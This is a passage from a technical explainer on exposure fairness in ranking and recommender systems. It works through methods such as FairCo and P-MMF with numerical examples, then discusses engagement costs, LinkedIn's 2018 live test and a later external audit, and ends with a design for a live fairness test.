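Users may dislike lists that change whenever they reload the page. Singh and Joachims suggest basing the draw on a code computed from the user's identity, so that the same person always gets the same list for the same search. This is fair to providers, because exposure still evens out across users. But if the aim is for every child to see some local-language videos, a child whose list has none will get that same list every time they repeat the search.

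The variation in quality between draws depends on how far the relevant items can move. *A Theoretical Framework for Risk Analysis of Stochastic Rankers* (Ganguly, 2026) analyses a list with one relevant item, measuring quality as 1 ÷ rank. If that item is at the top of a list of ten and moves to another rank at random, quality changes by 0.79 on average. If it starts at the bottom, the average change is 0.21. Policies that mostly swap neighbouring items, such as the two-list solution for the six applicants, are much less risky.

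Computing time was a serious obstacle to using the original method. Kletti and colleagues timed it on a laptop, using sets of fewer than 100 search results from a Microsoft dataset. On average, solving the linear programme took 2.1 seconds and splitting the table took another 29 seconds. Their method uses one exposure figure per item instead of a whole table, and needs at most N lists instead of (N − 1)² + 1. It took 0.56 seconds in total, which is still too slow for a system that must respond within milliseconds. It sets targets only for individual items, and they left group targets to later work.

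With only two groups and one constraint, using the multiplier is much faster. Sorting the six applicants by adjusted score gives the list that starts with A1 when λ is just below 0.015, and the list that starts with B1 when λ is just above it. A platform can therefore search for the value of λ at which exposure crosses the required level, then mix the lists on either side. This requires only repeated sorting, without solving for a table and splitting it.

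### What scores alone can't achieve

Many researchers build randomness into the scores instead of using the table. Nearly all of them use the Plackett–Luce model, according to *Exposure-Based Reinforcement Learning to Rank* (Oosterhuis, Jagerman and colleagues, 2026). The model fills a list from the top, and at each rank an item's chance of selection is proportional to e raised to the power of its score. Adding a certain kind of random noise to every score and then sorting gives the same result, so drawing a list takes very little computation. Oosterhuis and colleagues have also made these models easier to train for fairness. An engineer only has to write the goal as a formula based on exposure, and standard software handles the rest of the training.

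In June 2026, Singh, Kash and Ohannessian (2026), in *Scoring Is Not Enough*, proved that this approach can't reach every possible balance between usefulness and fairness. (This is Shubham Singh, not the Ashudeep Singh who wrote with Joachims.) They combine the two goals in one total:

α × usefulness − (1 − α) × unfairness

Usefulness is the discounted score. Unfairness is the size of the gap between the groups' average values of relevance × position weight, calculated separately for each list, so a list that favours A doesn't cancel out one that favours B. By this measure, both lists in the coin-toss solution are unfair, and alternating them doesn't reduce the unfairness.

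The proof uses the fact that a score depends only on the item, while fairness depends on the whole list. Suppose every item has a relevance of 1, so that all orders are equally useful. A fixed score that distinguishes the groups has to put either all the A items or all the B items on top. Here is the unfairness for two lists of four:

| Items in the list | A items on top | B items on top | Best order |
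|---|---|---|---|
| One A, three B | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.01 (B A B B) |
| Three A, one B | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.01 (A B A A) |

A score that favours B does better on the first list and worse on the second, and a score that favours A does the opposite. If both kinds of list occur, any fixed score is sometimes wrong. Neither score can produce the best order, which puts the lone item second.

Random noise doesn't solve this problem if it is added to each item independently. Sometimes the noisy scores will still put all of one group on top when the reverse order would be fairer. A policy that used the same noisy scores but reversed the order in those cases would do better. This holds for every α below 1, meaning whenever fairness has some weight. The gap between the two policies shrinks as usefulness gets more weight, or as the groups differ more in relevance.

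*Scoring Is Not Enough* also considers fairness across many lists, where gaps in opposite directions do cancel out. In one example, the best fixed score with zero unfairness had a usefulness of 11.75, while a linear programme covering all the lists reached 13.21. (The published figures contain an error, because at α = 0.8 and 0.9 the supposed optimum is worse than the best fixed score.) A platform could close the shortfall in usefulness by choosing one of two scoring functions at random for each list, because by the multiplier argument the best policy with zero unfairness sorts by adjusted scores and varies how it breaks ties. The objection to scoring is therefore stronger when each list has to be fair on its own.

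For that case, the paper proposes predicting relevance first and then re-ranking. A greedy version compares the best remaining item from each group at every rank and adds the one that gives the better total so far. Beam search keeps several partial lists at once, four in the main test, so that an early choice that looks good but works out badly doesn't spoil the result. Both run quickly, and neither needs retraining when α changes.

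On simulated lists of eight items, a trained Plackett–Luce model did no better than the best fixed score. Beam search came closest to the true optimum, which the researchers found by checking every order. The greedy version also came close when usefulness had more weight than fairness. Both re-rankers beat Plackett–Luce on a dataset of credit applicants, and the greedy version beat beam search when fairness had most of the weight. On MovieLens, the re-rankers did about as well as Plackett–Luce when the predictions came from a simple model that explained only 9% of the variation in ratings, and beat it when a slightly better model supplied them.

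The same problem would affect a platform that added a fixed bonus to the score of every local-language video. A bonus that balances a pool with many such videos can be wrong for a pool with only one. A re-ranker can adjust to each pool because it receives all the candidates before setting their order.

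## Holding shares across many users and over time

Random lists meet a target on average, but the exposure a group actually receives can still miss it by chance. A platform can instead keep a running total of each group's exposure and build every new list to make up shortfalls. Researchers call this amortised fairness. It can meet targets that no single list could, such as a share of 0.4% for a very small group.

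Counting over the whole day lets a service meet a target with less loss of relevance, but it can hide the fact that some viewers see no local-language videos. Suppose a video service has two audiences of equal size and shows each viewer one video. The best dominant-language video has a relevance score of 0.6 in both audiences, while the best local-language video scores 0.5 in the first and 0.2 in the second. The target is for half of all showings to be in the local language. If half of the showings in each audience must be in the local language, average relevance falls by 0.125. If only the total counts, the smallest possible loss is 0.05, which comes from showing local-language videos to everyone in the first audience and no one in the second.

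The service can then truthfully report that it met its target, although half its viewers never saw a local-language video. This can happen without anyone intending it, because any algorithm that minimises lost relevance will tend to produce this result. An auditor needs separate totals for each audience to detect it.

### Remembering past attention

Biega, Gummadi and Weikum (2018), in *Equity of Attention*, apply the idea to individual items. Over a series of lists, each item's total attention should be proportional to its total relevance. After scaling both so that they add up to 1 in each list, they measure the failure to achieve this as:

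unfairness = sum over items of |attention received so far − relevance accumulated so far|

For each new request, their algorithm looks for the order that minimizes this sum while keeping the list's NDCG above a floor θ.

Suppose apartments X, Y and Z have relevance scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and guests look only at the first result. At each search, a simple version of the rule adds each apartment's relevance to its running total, then gives first place to the apartment whose total most exceeds the number of times it has already been first. Over ten searches, the top results are X, Y, Z, X, X, Y, X, Z, Y and X. X comes first five times, Y three times and Z twice, exactly in proportion to their relevance.

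The quality floor can prevent this entirely. Under Biega and colleagues' version of NDCG, putting Y first scores 0.56 and putting Z first scores 0.36. If θ is 0.6, X always comes first, however large the others' shortfalls become. In one of their simulations, where relevance fell exponentially down the list and only the first place received attention, any floor of 0.5 or more left the ranking unchanged. As an alternative, they suggest limiting the average loss of quality over many lists, which would allow an occasional weaker list.

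They also tested the method on Airbnb listings in Boston, Geneva and Hong Kong, using guests' ratings as relevance. Sorting by rating made unfairness grow with every search. When the method ran without a quality floor, unfairness stayed limited and returned almost to zero each time every listing had taken a turn at the top. Geneva had 1,728 listings and Hong Kong 4,529, so a host could wait thousands of searches for that turn, which may be too late for someone who needs bookings this month.

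Biega and colleagues found less unfairness when they alternated between seven rankings of the same listings, by criteria such as cleanliness and location, because a high place in one could make up for a low place in another. *What's in a Query* (2025) also adds up attention and relevance over a stream of different searches, re-ordering each list of results without knowing what people will search for next. But places in different searches aren't always interchangeable. A job-seeker could appear near the top for badly paid jobs and near the bottom for well-paid ones, and still get the right total amount of attention.

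An early design from rural India addressed the risk of neglecting some listeners. Mobile Vaani is a voice service that people call from ordinary phones to hear and record messages about farming, health or local news. Muskaan, Dhaliwal and Seth (2019), in *Fairness and Diversity in the Recommendation and Ranking of Participatory Media Content*, designed a ranker for it with a memory of past exposure. Each message has a desired number of plays over a coming period, and its priority is:

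priority = desired exposure − exposure so far

The ranker rebuilds its list of ten messages every hour in order of priority. Ranking by priority alone could fill one caller's list with a single subtopic and still balance the totals, so Muskaan and colleagues also capped how many of the top places each subtopic could take. They describe the combination as short-term diversity with long-term fairness.

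The researchers tested it by replaying call logs for a topic on mothers' diets, which had five subtopics. The Gini coefficient for exposure among subtopics, where 0 means equality, was 0.76 under the human editors and 0.65 when the ranker followed listeners' preferences. It fell to 0.28 with a guaranteed minimum of 5% for each subtopic, and to 0.06 with equal shares. But some subtopics had only a few, poorly rated messages, and equal shares gave these far more exposure than the researchers wanted. A replay also can't show whether callers would have hung up on the new lists.

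### A bonus for groups that are behind

Morik, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Controlling Fairness and Bias in Dynamic Learning-to-Rank*, treat the problem as engineers treat temperature control. Their method, FairCo, measures how far each group is behind and adds a bonus in proportion to the gap:

gap for group G = highest value among the groups of [total exposure per item ÷ average relevance] − the same quantity for G

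ranking score = relevance + λ × gap

The group that is furthest ahead has a gap of zero and gets no bonus. The setting λ determines how strongly the ranker reacts.

The six applicants from the first section show how this works. Group A's average relevance is 0.79 and group B's is 0.76. With λ = 0.05, the first three rounds are:

| Round | Bonus for B | Resulting list | Exposure per applicant, A | Exposure per applicant, B | B's gap afterwards |
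|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | A1 A2 A3 B1 B2 B3 | 0.71 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.019 | A1 A2 B1 A3 B2 B3 | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.035 | B1 A1 B2 A2 B3 A3 | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.48 |

FairCo has no history in round 1, so it sorts by score. After that round, the gap is 0.71/0.79 − 0.39/0.76, or 0.38, which gives each woman a bonus of 0.019 in round 2, enough to lift B1 above A3. By round 3 the bonus is large enough to put a woman first, and the gap shrinks.

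After that the gap goes up and down but never reaches 0.8. Since it is a running total, the average gap per list after 1,000 lists is below 0.001. Morik and colleagues prove that, once the relevance estimates have settled, the average always shrinks in proportion to 1 ÷ the number of lists. They found that λ = 0.01 worked well in all their experiments. With that value, FairCo would first put a woman at the top in round 13 of this example. It would then alternate between the same two lists as the linear programme in the previous section, in almost the same proportions, using only sorting. In their own simulations, Morik and colleagues found no evidence that a linear programme did better than FairCo, and it took far more computation.

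FairCo gives an item the same bonus whoever the user is. In the two-audience example, any bonus between 0.1 and 0.4 puts local-language videos first for everyone in the first audience and no one in the second. FairCo would stop increasing the bonus once the total was on target, even if the second audience still saw none of these videos in first place. Keeping a separate total and bonus for each audience would prevent this, although a small audience would take longer to reach its target because it receives fewer lists.

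The correction can also be abrupt if a group has had too little exposure for a long time. If a platform sorted the six applicants by score 300 times, then switched on FairCo and included those lists in its count, group B's gap would be 115. With λ = 0.01, the bonus would be 1.15, which is more than the full 0-to-1 range of relevance scores. All three women would rank above all three men for roughly the next 250 lists. That does little harm when the applicants are equally good, but if a group's items were irrelevant, users would see a long run of poor lists. Limiting the bonus or restarting the count avoids this but leaves part of the past shortfall uncorrected.

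In tests with 100 films from five studios, FairCo equalised either exposure or clicks relative to relevance, with a small loss of NDCG. However, equalising clicks could make exposure less equal.

### A running price for each provider

Xu, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *P-MMF*, pursue max-min fairness, which raises the exposure of the worst-off provider. (This is the method that Li and colleagues tested under the name PMMF.) Each provider has a price, and the ranker picks the items with the highest value of:

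adjusted score = relevance − provider's price

After each list, prices change according to the places that providers received. Leaving out some scaling and smoothing, the rule is:

new price = old price + step × (places received − places allotted)

Suppose two channels compete for one place per list, each is allotted half a place, and the step is 0.08. Their videos score 0.60 and 0.50. The stronger channel wins the first list, so the penalty subtracted from its score rises to 0.04. The weaker channel's penalty falls to −0.04, which raises its score. The adjusted scores are 0.56 and 0.54, and the stronger channel wins again. The penalties move to 0.08 and −0.08, the adjusted scores become 0.52 and 0.58, and the weaker channel wins. From then on the channels take turns.

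Unlike FairCo's bonus, the subsidy has a limit, which depends on the weight the platform gives to fairness. Each provider also has a maximum number of places, and once it has used them all, its items disappear from the lists until the next period. In the experiments, each period lasted for 256 users, after which the prices and allowances reset. The reset prevents old shortfalls from distorting later lists, but it also means that later periods don't make up for them.

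These experiments defined the "worst-off" provider as the one with the least exposure relative to its catalogue size, so the method had a built-in catalogue target, which rewards providers for having more items. The maximums were also strict. On Yelp data, where each of 23 cities counted as a provider, no city's exposure could be more than about 4% above its catalogue share.

P-MMF had the best combined score for relevance and fairness in all 12 main comparisons, but in 11 of them it beat the next-best method by 2% or less. In seven, that method was a simple rule that adjusted scores by each provider's gap from the worst-off provider. Speed is the stronger practical reason to use P-MMF. It needs one score adjustment per provider instead of one per item, and took 17 to 40 milliseconds per request even as the catalogue grew to 200,000 items.

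Later work describes the same kind of adjustment in economic terms. *A Taxation Perspective for Fair Re-ranking* (2024) shows that earlier methods, whether they add fairness to the objective or impose it as a constraint, amount to a tax or subsidy on each item at a chosen rate. *Understanding Accuracy-Fairness Trade-offs in Re-ranking through Elasticity in Economics* (2025) compares a fairness rule for items to a sales tax. Sellers pass part of the tax on to customers, and the fairness rule similarly affects users by making their lists less accurate. Elasticity measures how much gets passed on, and the paper's re-ranker, ElasticRank, uses it to adjust the order. *The Attention Market* (2026) treats the ranking score as the price of attention, which rises with excess demand and falls with excess supply until the two balance. Fairness then acts as a single tax on that market. These accounts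 help explain and compare the algorithms, but a platform still has to decide whose exposure to reduce and by how much.

### Training an adapter instead of keeping a total

FairCo and P-MMF adjust scores while the service runs. *Post-hoc Provider Fairness Adaptation via Hierarchical Exposure Alignment* learns the adjustments in advance. It freezes a trained recommender and adds an adapter, a small neural network with about 2,000 parameters. The adapter takes the recommender's numerical descriptions of a user and an item, and outputs a number to add to that item's score. If a platform changes its fairness target, it has to retrain only the adapter.

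Sorting normally blocks this kind of training, because a tiny change in a score either leaves the order alone or makes two items swap abruptly. The method replaces each swap with a partial one, so that every item has a probability of being at each rank and the training can adjust scores smoothly. It then minimises:

weight 1 × distance from the target between groups + weight 2 × distance from the target within groups + weight 3 × loss of NDCG

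The distances are Kullback–Leibler divergences. Separating the two levels lets a platform choose how much weight to give each. The tests divided providers into the 20% with the most past exposure, the middle 60% and the bottom 20%, and set each group's target at a third of exposure. If the adapter met those targets exactly, with equal exposure inside each group, a provider in the middle group would get a third as much as one in the top or bottom group.

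The main results, with BPRMF as the frozen recommender, were:

| Data | NDCG | Gini coefficient | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Beauty | 0.100 → 0.094 | 0.726 → 0.628 | 2.07 → 2.25 |
| Amazon Movies & TV | 0.114 → 0.107 | 0.773 → 0.640 | 1.97 → 1.75 |
| RateBeer | 0.495 → 0.428 | 0.942 → 0.847 | 4.82 → 4.76 |

NDCG fell by 5.7%, 6.2% and 13.5%, although the loss of accuracy is called negligible in the abstract. It was still the smallest loss among the fairness methods tested, but the next best was within 1% on both Amazon datasets. The coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, got worse on Amazon Beauty. This measure ranks systems in the same order as the GEI at α = 2, so it is most sensitive to providers with very high exposure.

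The two-level design helped most clearly within groups. CPFair, a re-ranker, moved more exposure away from the top group than the adapter did, but most of it went to a few providers in the middle and bottom groups. The adapter spread exposure more evenly. ElasticRank's results again depended on the measure. On Amazon Beauty, it improved the Gini coefficient to 0.642 but raised the coefficient of variation to 3.33.

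The adapter stores no history while it runs. If the audience changes, or a group suddenly uploads fewer videos, its adjustments stay the same until someone retrains it. The method also has trouble with new providers, because it groups providers by past exposure, which new ones lack.

### When shown items become training data

All these methods depend on relevance scores, which the recommender learns partly from how users respond to its own lists. Morik and colleagues illustrate the danger with a news site that ranks 20 articles by how many people have read them. The first reader sees the articles in random order and picks one. That article moves to the top, where more people see and read it, so its early luck gives it a lasting advantage.

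To correct for this, FairCo divides each click by the probability that the user looked at that position:

estimated relevance = average over lists of [click ÷ probability of looking]

Half of users look at rank 3, so a click there counts as two. In a simulation with 30 news articles, the error stayed at about 0.25 for estimates based on raw counts but approached zero for the corrected estimates. The simulated users behaved exactly as the position weights assumed, though, and real users may not.

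Correcting the scores doesn't equalise exposure. In another version of the test, a block of right-leaning readers arrived first, then an equally large block of left-leaning readers, and finally a balanced mix. Ranking by raw counts gave right-leaning articles a lasting head start. With the corrected estimates, the inequality in clicks relative to relevance no longer depended on the size of the blocks, but it stayed high. Only FairCo kept the inequality low throughout.

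The correction also needs every item to have some chance of being seen. Many recommenders assume that a user doesn't want an item they didn't click, even if they never saw it, so a provider with no exposure keeps getting evidence against it. *LTP-MMF* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2023) simulated this with 512 users and a recommender interacting 100 times. In each round, the recommender found the best trade-off between its current scores and max-min fairness, then updated the scores. Providers with little exposure still got less and less of it, especially when lists were short. Part of the difference is that longer lists have more places to give, but they also produce feedback on more providers.

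Their remedy adds an exploration bonus to the P-MMF score:

adjusted score = relevance − price + bonus for uncertainty

The bonus is large for items with little feedback and shrinks as feedback arrives, so the system tries neglected items often enough to learn whether people like them. Xu and colleagues report that this method outperformed the others in the long run. But they first removed providers with fewer than five items, which eliminated 51% of providers in the Amazon beauty data and 61% in the baby products data. The test therefore mostly left out the smallest providers, whom max-min fairness is supposed to help.

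Changes in supply and traffic affect each method differently. An item that joins Biega and colleagues' system starts with neither a surplus nor a shortfall of exposure, so it ranks between items that are ahead and items that are behind. Items that appear rarely, such as answers by occasional contributors to the question site Stack Exchange, need a longer period to reach their share. Mobile Vaani could plan a month's exposure because its budget capped the number of calls each hour, which kept traffic steady. A video service can't assume steady traffic if its child audience disappears during school hours. If local-language videos fall behind in the morning, a system that tracks a single total for the whole service may make up the difference late at night, when only adults are watching.

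Generative recommenders, which can write the list directly, have a similar feedback problem. Chen and colleagues found that fine-tuning can penalise plausible items that a user merely didn't pick. Running totals and prices can still work if the model generates several hundred candidates with scores, as OneRec can. If it outputs only the finished list, the platform has nothing left to re-rank and would have to apply the bonus or price as the model generates each item. The adapter would also need redesigning, since it relies on a fixed numerical description of every user and item and was tested only on three recommenders of that older kind.

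## What the intervention costs in engagement

Moving exposure between groups usually means showing people items that the system predicts they will like slightly less. The resulting loss in engagement depends on the platform, the exposure target and the groups, so no single percentage describes it. A platform can estimate its own loss by plotting fairness against usefulness, then testing the prediction with real users.

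### Drawing and reading the curve

Engineers draw the curve by running the re-ranker at several strengths, from no effect to the full target, and plotting each result as a point. One axis shows the group's share of exposure and the other the usefulness lost. Singh and colleagues get their points by varying α, the weight on usefulness in their combined total.

The table gives the smallest possible losses for the six applicants from the first section. The middle column uses their original scores, with group averages 0.03 apart. In the last column, every woman's score is 0.27 lower, which puts the averages 0.30 apart.

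| Group B's share of exposure | Usefulness lost, scores 0.03 apart | Usefulness lost, scores 0.30 apart |
|---|---|---|
| 35.5% (sorted by score) | 0 | 0 |
| 37.6% | 0.03% | 0.86% |
| 42.9% | 0.16% | 3.1% |
| 50% (equal exposure) | 0.43% | 6.2% |

Equal exposure reduces usefulness about 14 times as much when the scores are further apart. The usefulness lost per unit of exposure moved is the difference in score between the items that trade places.

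The best policy first makes the swaps that lose the least, so the curve never gets flatter as the target rises. With the original scores, the first swap is between applicants whose scores differ by 0.01 and the last swaps are between applicants whose scores differ by 0.03, so the slope triples. Going about halfway to equal exposure (42.9%) incurs just over a third of the full loss. In the last column, every swap is between applicants whose scores differ by 0.28 to 0.30, so the curve is almost straight and stopping halfway avoids only about half of the loss.

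Economists use the term Pareto front for the curve showing the smallest loss of usefulness achievable at each share of exposure. A policy that loses more than this is wasteful, because another policy would give the group as much exposure with a smaller loss. Two re-rankers should be compared at the same share of exposure or the same loss, since a method can appear to lose little usefulness only because it was run at a setting that shifts little exposure.

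Engineers can also draw the curve from live use. For *PinRec* (2025), Pinterest's engineers varied how much the home feed weighted saving posts relative to clicking on them across five groups of users, then plotted the two rates against each other with error bars. That curve compares two kinds of engagement, but testing five strengths of an exposure target in the same way would produce a curve for fairness.

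### What offline tests get wrong

The table shows losses of predicted relevance. Companies have three other ways to measure usefulness, which can give conflicting results. An offline test compares each list with choices that users have already made, usually using NDCG. An A/B test gives the new lists to some users at random and the old ones to the rest, then compares what the two groups watch or buy. Measures of long-term satisfaction track whether people still use and value the service months later.

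Offline tests can greatly overstate how much engagement re-ranking loses, because they count an item as a miss even if the user was never shown it. Suppose a service showed a dominant-language video to everyone, and 40% watched it. It showed a local-language video to a random 10% of users, and 35% of those watched it. For every 100 users, the records contain 40 views of the first video and 3.5 of the second. An offline test of replacing the first with the second would find a 91% drop in views. If everyone had been shown the second video, the drop would have been 12.5%. FairCo's method of correcting clicks would fix this overestimate if the platform knows each user's chance of being shown the video.

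Position bias distorts the records too. In *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*, Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019) gave this as a reason for testing LinkedIn's re-rankers on simulated data instead of the company's logs.

Offline tests can also understate the loss of engagement. They replay past visits, so they can't show whether a poor list would make someone close the app. If 99% of users return each week under the old lists and 98.9% under the new ones, after a year the service has 5% fewer of its original users than it would have had with the old lists. A one-week live test would probably miss the weekly difference of 0.1 percentage points.

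A live test can also miss most of the loss in engagement if it counts only the stories people open. *The Price of Isolation* (2026) reports a test in which some viewers had a smaller catalogue of new and little-seen posts. Views of stories from these posts fell by 1.2%, views lasting at least three seconds by 12.6%, and completed stories by 19%.

Simulations can cover longer periods, but their results depend on how the simulated users behave. *The Order of Recommendation Matters* (Jaoua, Pagan and colleagues, 2025) simulates a new platform that first shows each user two creators, one after the other. The platform shows every possible pair, in both orders, to equal groups of users, then recommends as usual. Each creator reached at least the follower rank its quality deserved in 80% or more of the runs. Without the opening comparisons, the worst-served creator did so in 57% or 58% of runs,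 depending on the recommender.

User satisfaction held up in that simulation, but it was measured as the quality of the best creator a user followed, and the simulation assumed that all users agreed about quality and that none could leave. When Jaoua and colleagues started from film ratings that already favoured some items, the benefit shrank as that bias grew. The benefit should therefore be smaller on an established platform than on a new one.

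### LinkedIn's live test

LinkedIn ran an early full-scale live test of a fairness re-ranker, DetGreedy, for three weeks in 2018. A random half of several hundred thousand recruiters saw candidate lists re-ranked toward the gender mix of all the candidates who met their search criteria. The other half saw lists sorted by score.

| Measure | Sorted by score | Re-ranked |
|---|---|---|
| Searches that met every minimum count | 33% | 95% |
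| Average skew of the worse-off gender in the top 100 | −0.259 | −0.011 |
| Messages sent to candidates | baseline | within ±1% |
| Messages that got a positive reply | baseline | within ±1% |

The skews mean the worse-off gender rose from about 77% to about 99% of its target share. Neither change in messages was statistically significant.

This is good evidence that balancing the lists did not cause a large loss, but it doesn't rule out a small one. The paper gives no confidence intervals, and other companies care about changes of much less than 1%. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a five-week test in which a streaming service showed written explanations of its recommendations to tens of millions of members. The service treated as meaningful a 0.2% rise in viewing of unfamiliar titles and a 0.3% rise in sessions where someone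 found something to play. A loss of that size could have gone undetected in LinkedIn's test.

Recruiter search is also a favourable case for re-ranking. Everyone in the pool has met the recruiter's criteria, and recruiters often look through many candidates, so swapping people with similar scores may make little difference. Someone who opens a video app and watches whatever comes first could react more strongly to a changed order. The test measured messages and replies over three weeks, not who got hired.

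### An outside audit of the same search

Seven years after LinkedIn's test, Behzad, Devic and colleagues (2025) studied the company's rankings without its permission in *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search*. Using Recruiter Lite, a cheaper version of the product, they ran 78 searches from New York between December 2024 and May 2025 and collected data on about 26,000 candidates. They inferred gender mostly from first names, and these labels matched their hand labels for 95% of the 5,700 profiles they checked.

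To measure the gender mix of whole candidate pools, the researchers wrote searches narrow enough that they could collect every result. In nearly every search, women held a smaller share of the top 25 places than of the full pool. The difference almost disappeared after about rank 75, but recruiters may never look that far down the list.

Behzad and colleagues could calculate skew reliably for twelve searches, whose lists were complete enough. At ranks 25, 50, 75 and 100, the average skew of the worse-off gender was significantly further below zero than the −0.011 that LinkedIn had reported. Rounding explains some of the difference. If women make up 30% of a pool, DetGreedy requires at least seven women in the top 25, but seven gives a skew of −0.07. The researchers therefore subtracted the best skew achievable at each rank, and women were still substantially underrepresented at the top of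 the lists. Random errors in the gender labels are unlikely to explain this, because they usually make groups look more alike.

The audit also repeated searches over five days. Women who appeared in the top 25 or top 50 on the first day were about 7 percentage points more likely than men to have dropped out of those results on a later day, so a recruiter who returns to a search could miss them. The researchers could not tell whether candidates disappeared because they found jobs or because the algorithm reordered them.

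These findings do not prove the 2018 results wrong, because the audit covered a small set of searches on a different version of the product, and LinkedIn may have changed its method. In *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn*, Quiñonero-Candela, Jain and colleagues (2023) separate equal treatment by the AI from what they call product equity, which includes efforts to make outcomes more equal. They class re-ranking as product equity and describe matching each page of results to the qualified pool. This would not constrain the order within a page, but it should still balance the first page, where the audit found a shortfall.

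Behzad and colleagues had no data on recruiters' messages, so they couldn't estimate how much balancing the lists reduces engagement now. If the top of LinkedIn's lists is less balanced than it was in 2018, the small reduction measured then may no longer apply.

### Live tests from 2025 and 2026

Other companies have recently moved exposure towards neglected items for commercial reasons. The clearest numbers come from a seven-day test on a video platform in *Rethinking ANN-based Retrieval* (2026), which changed how the system retrieves candidates:

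| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Views of videos with under 5,000 previous views | +279% |
| Views of videos with 5,000 to 50,000 previous views | +54% |
| Views of videos with at least 100,000 previous views | −2% |
| Likes, shares and similar responses | +0.08% |
| Variety of interests in what people engaged with | +0.30% |

The least-seen videos gained a great deal while the most popular lost very little, presumably because the least-seen had so few views to begin with. Engagement did not fall. But the new retrieval method could pick whichever obscure videos suited each user best, whereas a fairness target requires the platform to recommend items from a particular group even when better matches exist outside it. The test therefore shows that a platform can move attention away from its most popular videos with little or no loss of engagement, but it doesn't show that a language target could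 be met with as little loss.

The shopping platform Taobao tried something similar in its video feed. *From Waste to Discovery* (2026) describes a system that takes high-scoring candidates that the user was never shown and inserts them into later recommendations. Taobao's engineers tested it for more than a week on a feed with tens of millions of daily users. They counted views, completed views and how many categories each user saw for the first time in 15 days.

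Taobao's experiment included a comparison without the score filter, which is the most useful part of its design to copy in a fairness test. If randomly chosen items worked just as well, the benefit would come from novelty rather than good matches. A platform testing a language target could similarly show one group of users the local-language videos with the best scores and another group random ones from the pool. If both groups watched them equally, the platform would know that its scores for local-language videos were nearly useless.

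### The same method can be cheap or expensive

Results from one dataset don't transfer reliably to another. *A Personalized Framework for Consumer and Producer Group Fairness Optimization* (Rahmani, Naghiaei and Deldjoo, 2024) tests the re-ranker CPFair on eight datasets with four recommenders. CPFair adds up the relevance scores of the chosen items and subtracts two penalties. One grows with the gap in accuracy between two groups of users, and the other with the gap in list places between popular and less popular items. Setting either penalty to zero makes CPFair consider only users or only providers.

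Averaged over all 32 combinations of data and recommender, the provider-only version lowered accuracy by 2.7%, while the version with both penalties raised it by 1.3%. Individual results varied far more. These are some of the published figures for the provider-only version:

| Data | Recommender | Places for less popular items | Change in NDCG | NDCG lost per percentage point moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
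| Epinions (reviews) | PF | 17% → 38% | −5.3% | 0.25% |
| Epinions (reviews) | VAECF | 8% → 41% | −15.3% | 0.45% |
| Last.fm (music) | WMF | 55% → 67% | −9.1% | 0.80% |
| Last.fm (music) | VAECF | 22% → 62% | −8.3% | 0.21% |

On Last.fm, moving one percentage point of places to less popular items reduced recommendation quality almost four times as much with WMF as with VAECF. WMF already gave these items more than half of the places, so there were probably few swaps left that would do little harm to quality. CONFIGRE's effect on NDCG also varied, from a loss of a fifth to a gain of a third.

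How researchers tune a method also matters. In another of the paper's results for VAECF on Epinions, the loss was only 1.4%, but less popular items rose only from 8% of places to 11%. Rahmani and colleagues ran the same provider-only method both times, with different definitions of the user groups. Those groups shouldn't affect a rule about items, but the researchers chose the rule's strength using a combined score that included the gap between user groups, which probably explains the difference. Someone who read only one of the two results could conclude that the method's loss is about 1%, or about 15%.

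An average can also hide serious harm to some users. In one test on Last.fm, Rahmani and colleagues compared the 20% of users who listened to the most popular items with everyone else. With both penalties applied, VAECF's NDCG fell by 86% for the first group and rose by 12% for the others. The paper's combined measure counted this as a 149% improvement in fairness, because it keeps improving when a gap reverses and widens in the other direction. An auditor should use the absolute size of the gap instead.

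A replication study on fairness to users found the same sensitivity. Rahmani, Naghiaei and colleagues (2022) retested a method that narrows the accuracy gap between two groups of users, using eight datasets and six recommenders (*Experiments on Generalizability of User-Oriented Fairness in Recommender Systems*). They defined the advantaged group as either the most active 5% of users or the 20% with the most popular items in their histories. With NeuMF on Epinions, the method closed 86% of the gap under the first definition and 19% under the second. With VAECF on Last.fm, it closed none of the gap under the first and 97% under the second.

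On average, NDCG rose by 4.4% in the replication. This is plausible because the disadvantaged users made up 80% to 95% of all users, so helping them raises the overall average. The replication team also notes that the original method assumed access to relevance judgements, which record what users liked. No platform has those when it builds a list, so the team estimated relevance from the training data. When an offline result shows fairness improving accuracy, it is worth checking whether the re-ranker had access to relevance judgements.

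### Why a company may not know its own cost

Engineers often have little time to find out how an intervention affects engagement. In *Fairness-in-the-Workflow*, Yan, Harvey and colleagues (2025) interviewed 11 people who built recommenders at seven large technology companies. All 11 spent 10% or less of their time on fairness. They typically wrote more than five new fairness measures per project, partly because their companies had documented earlier ones poorly. Some had thousands of groups to consider.

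Some also feared that a fairness method might harm a working system. One said of methods from academic research: "If the model performance drops a lot, it is a disaster." Fairness specialists usually joined only once a model was in live testing, when changes are harder to make. Engineers couldn't use old data to find out earlier whether a method would hurt performance, because they couldn't predict how users would respond to the new recommendations.

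The interviews took place in 2022 and included only technical staff, so they may not describe these companies now. Published research has a similar gap, though. The 2025 review *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* found that 54% of studies measured only performance, 17% only fairness and 29% both. Live tests and work from industry were the most likely to use performance measures. A company that measures only performance can't draw the curve because it has no figures for fairness.

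### A plan for a live test

A video service that wants to raise the local language's share of exposure from 20% to 40% could randomly assign users to five groups, with targets of 20%, 25%, 30%, 35% and 40%. This would give it five points on the curve of engagement against exposure. A sixth group could get the 40% target filled with random local-language videos, to check whether the relevance scores help.

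The service should write down its measures before the intervention starts. For exposure, it needs the local language's share for each user and the number of users who saw no local-language videos. For engagement, it should count completed videos and total viewing time as well as clicks, and compare responses to promoted videos with responses to the ones they replaced. It could use a short survey to check whether people like what they watch, and count how many return each week to check whether they are leaving.

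The size of the test depends on the smallest loss that matters. A common rule of thumb, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change, is:

users per group ≈ 16 × (standard deviation ÷ mean)² ÷ (smallest relative loss that matters)²

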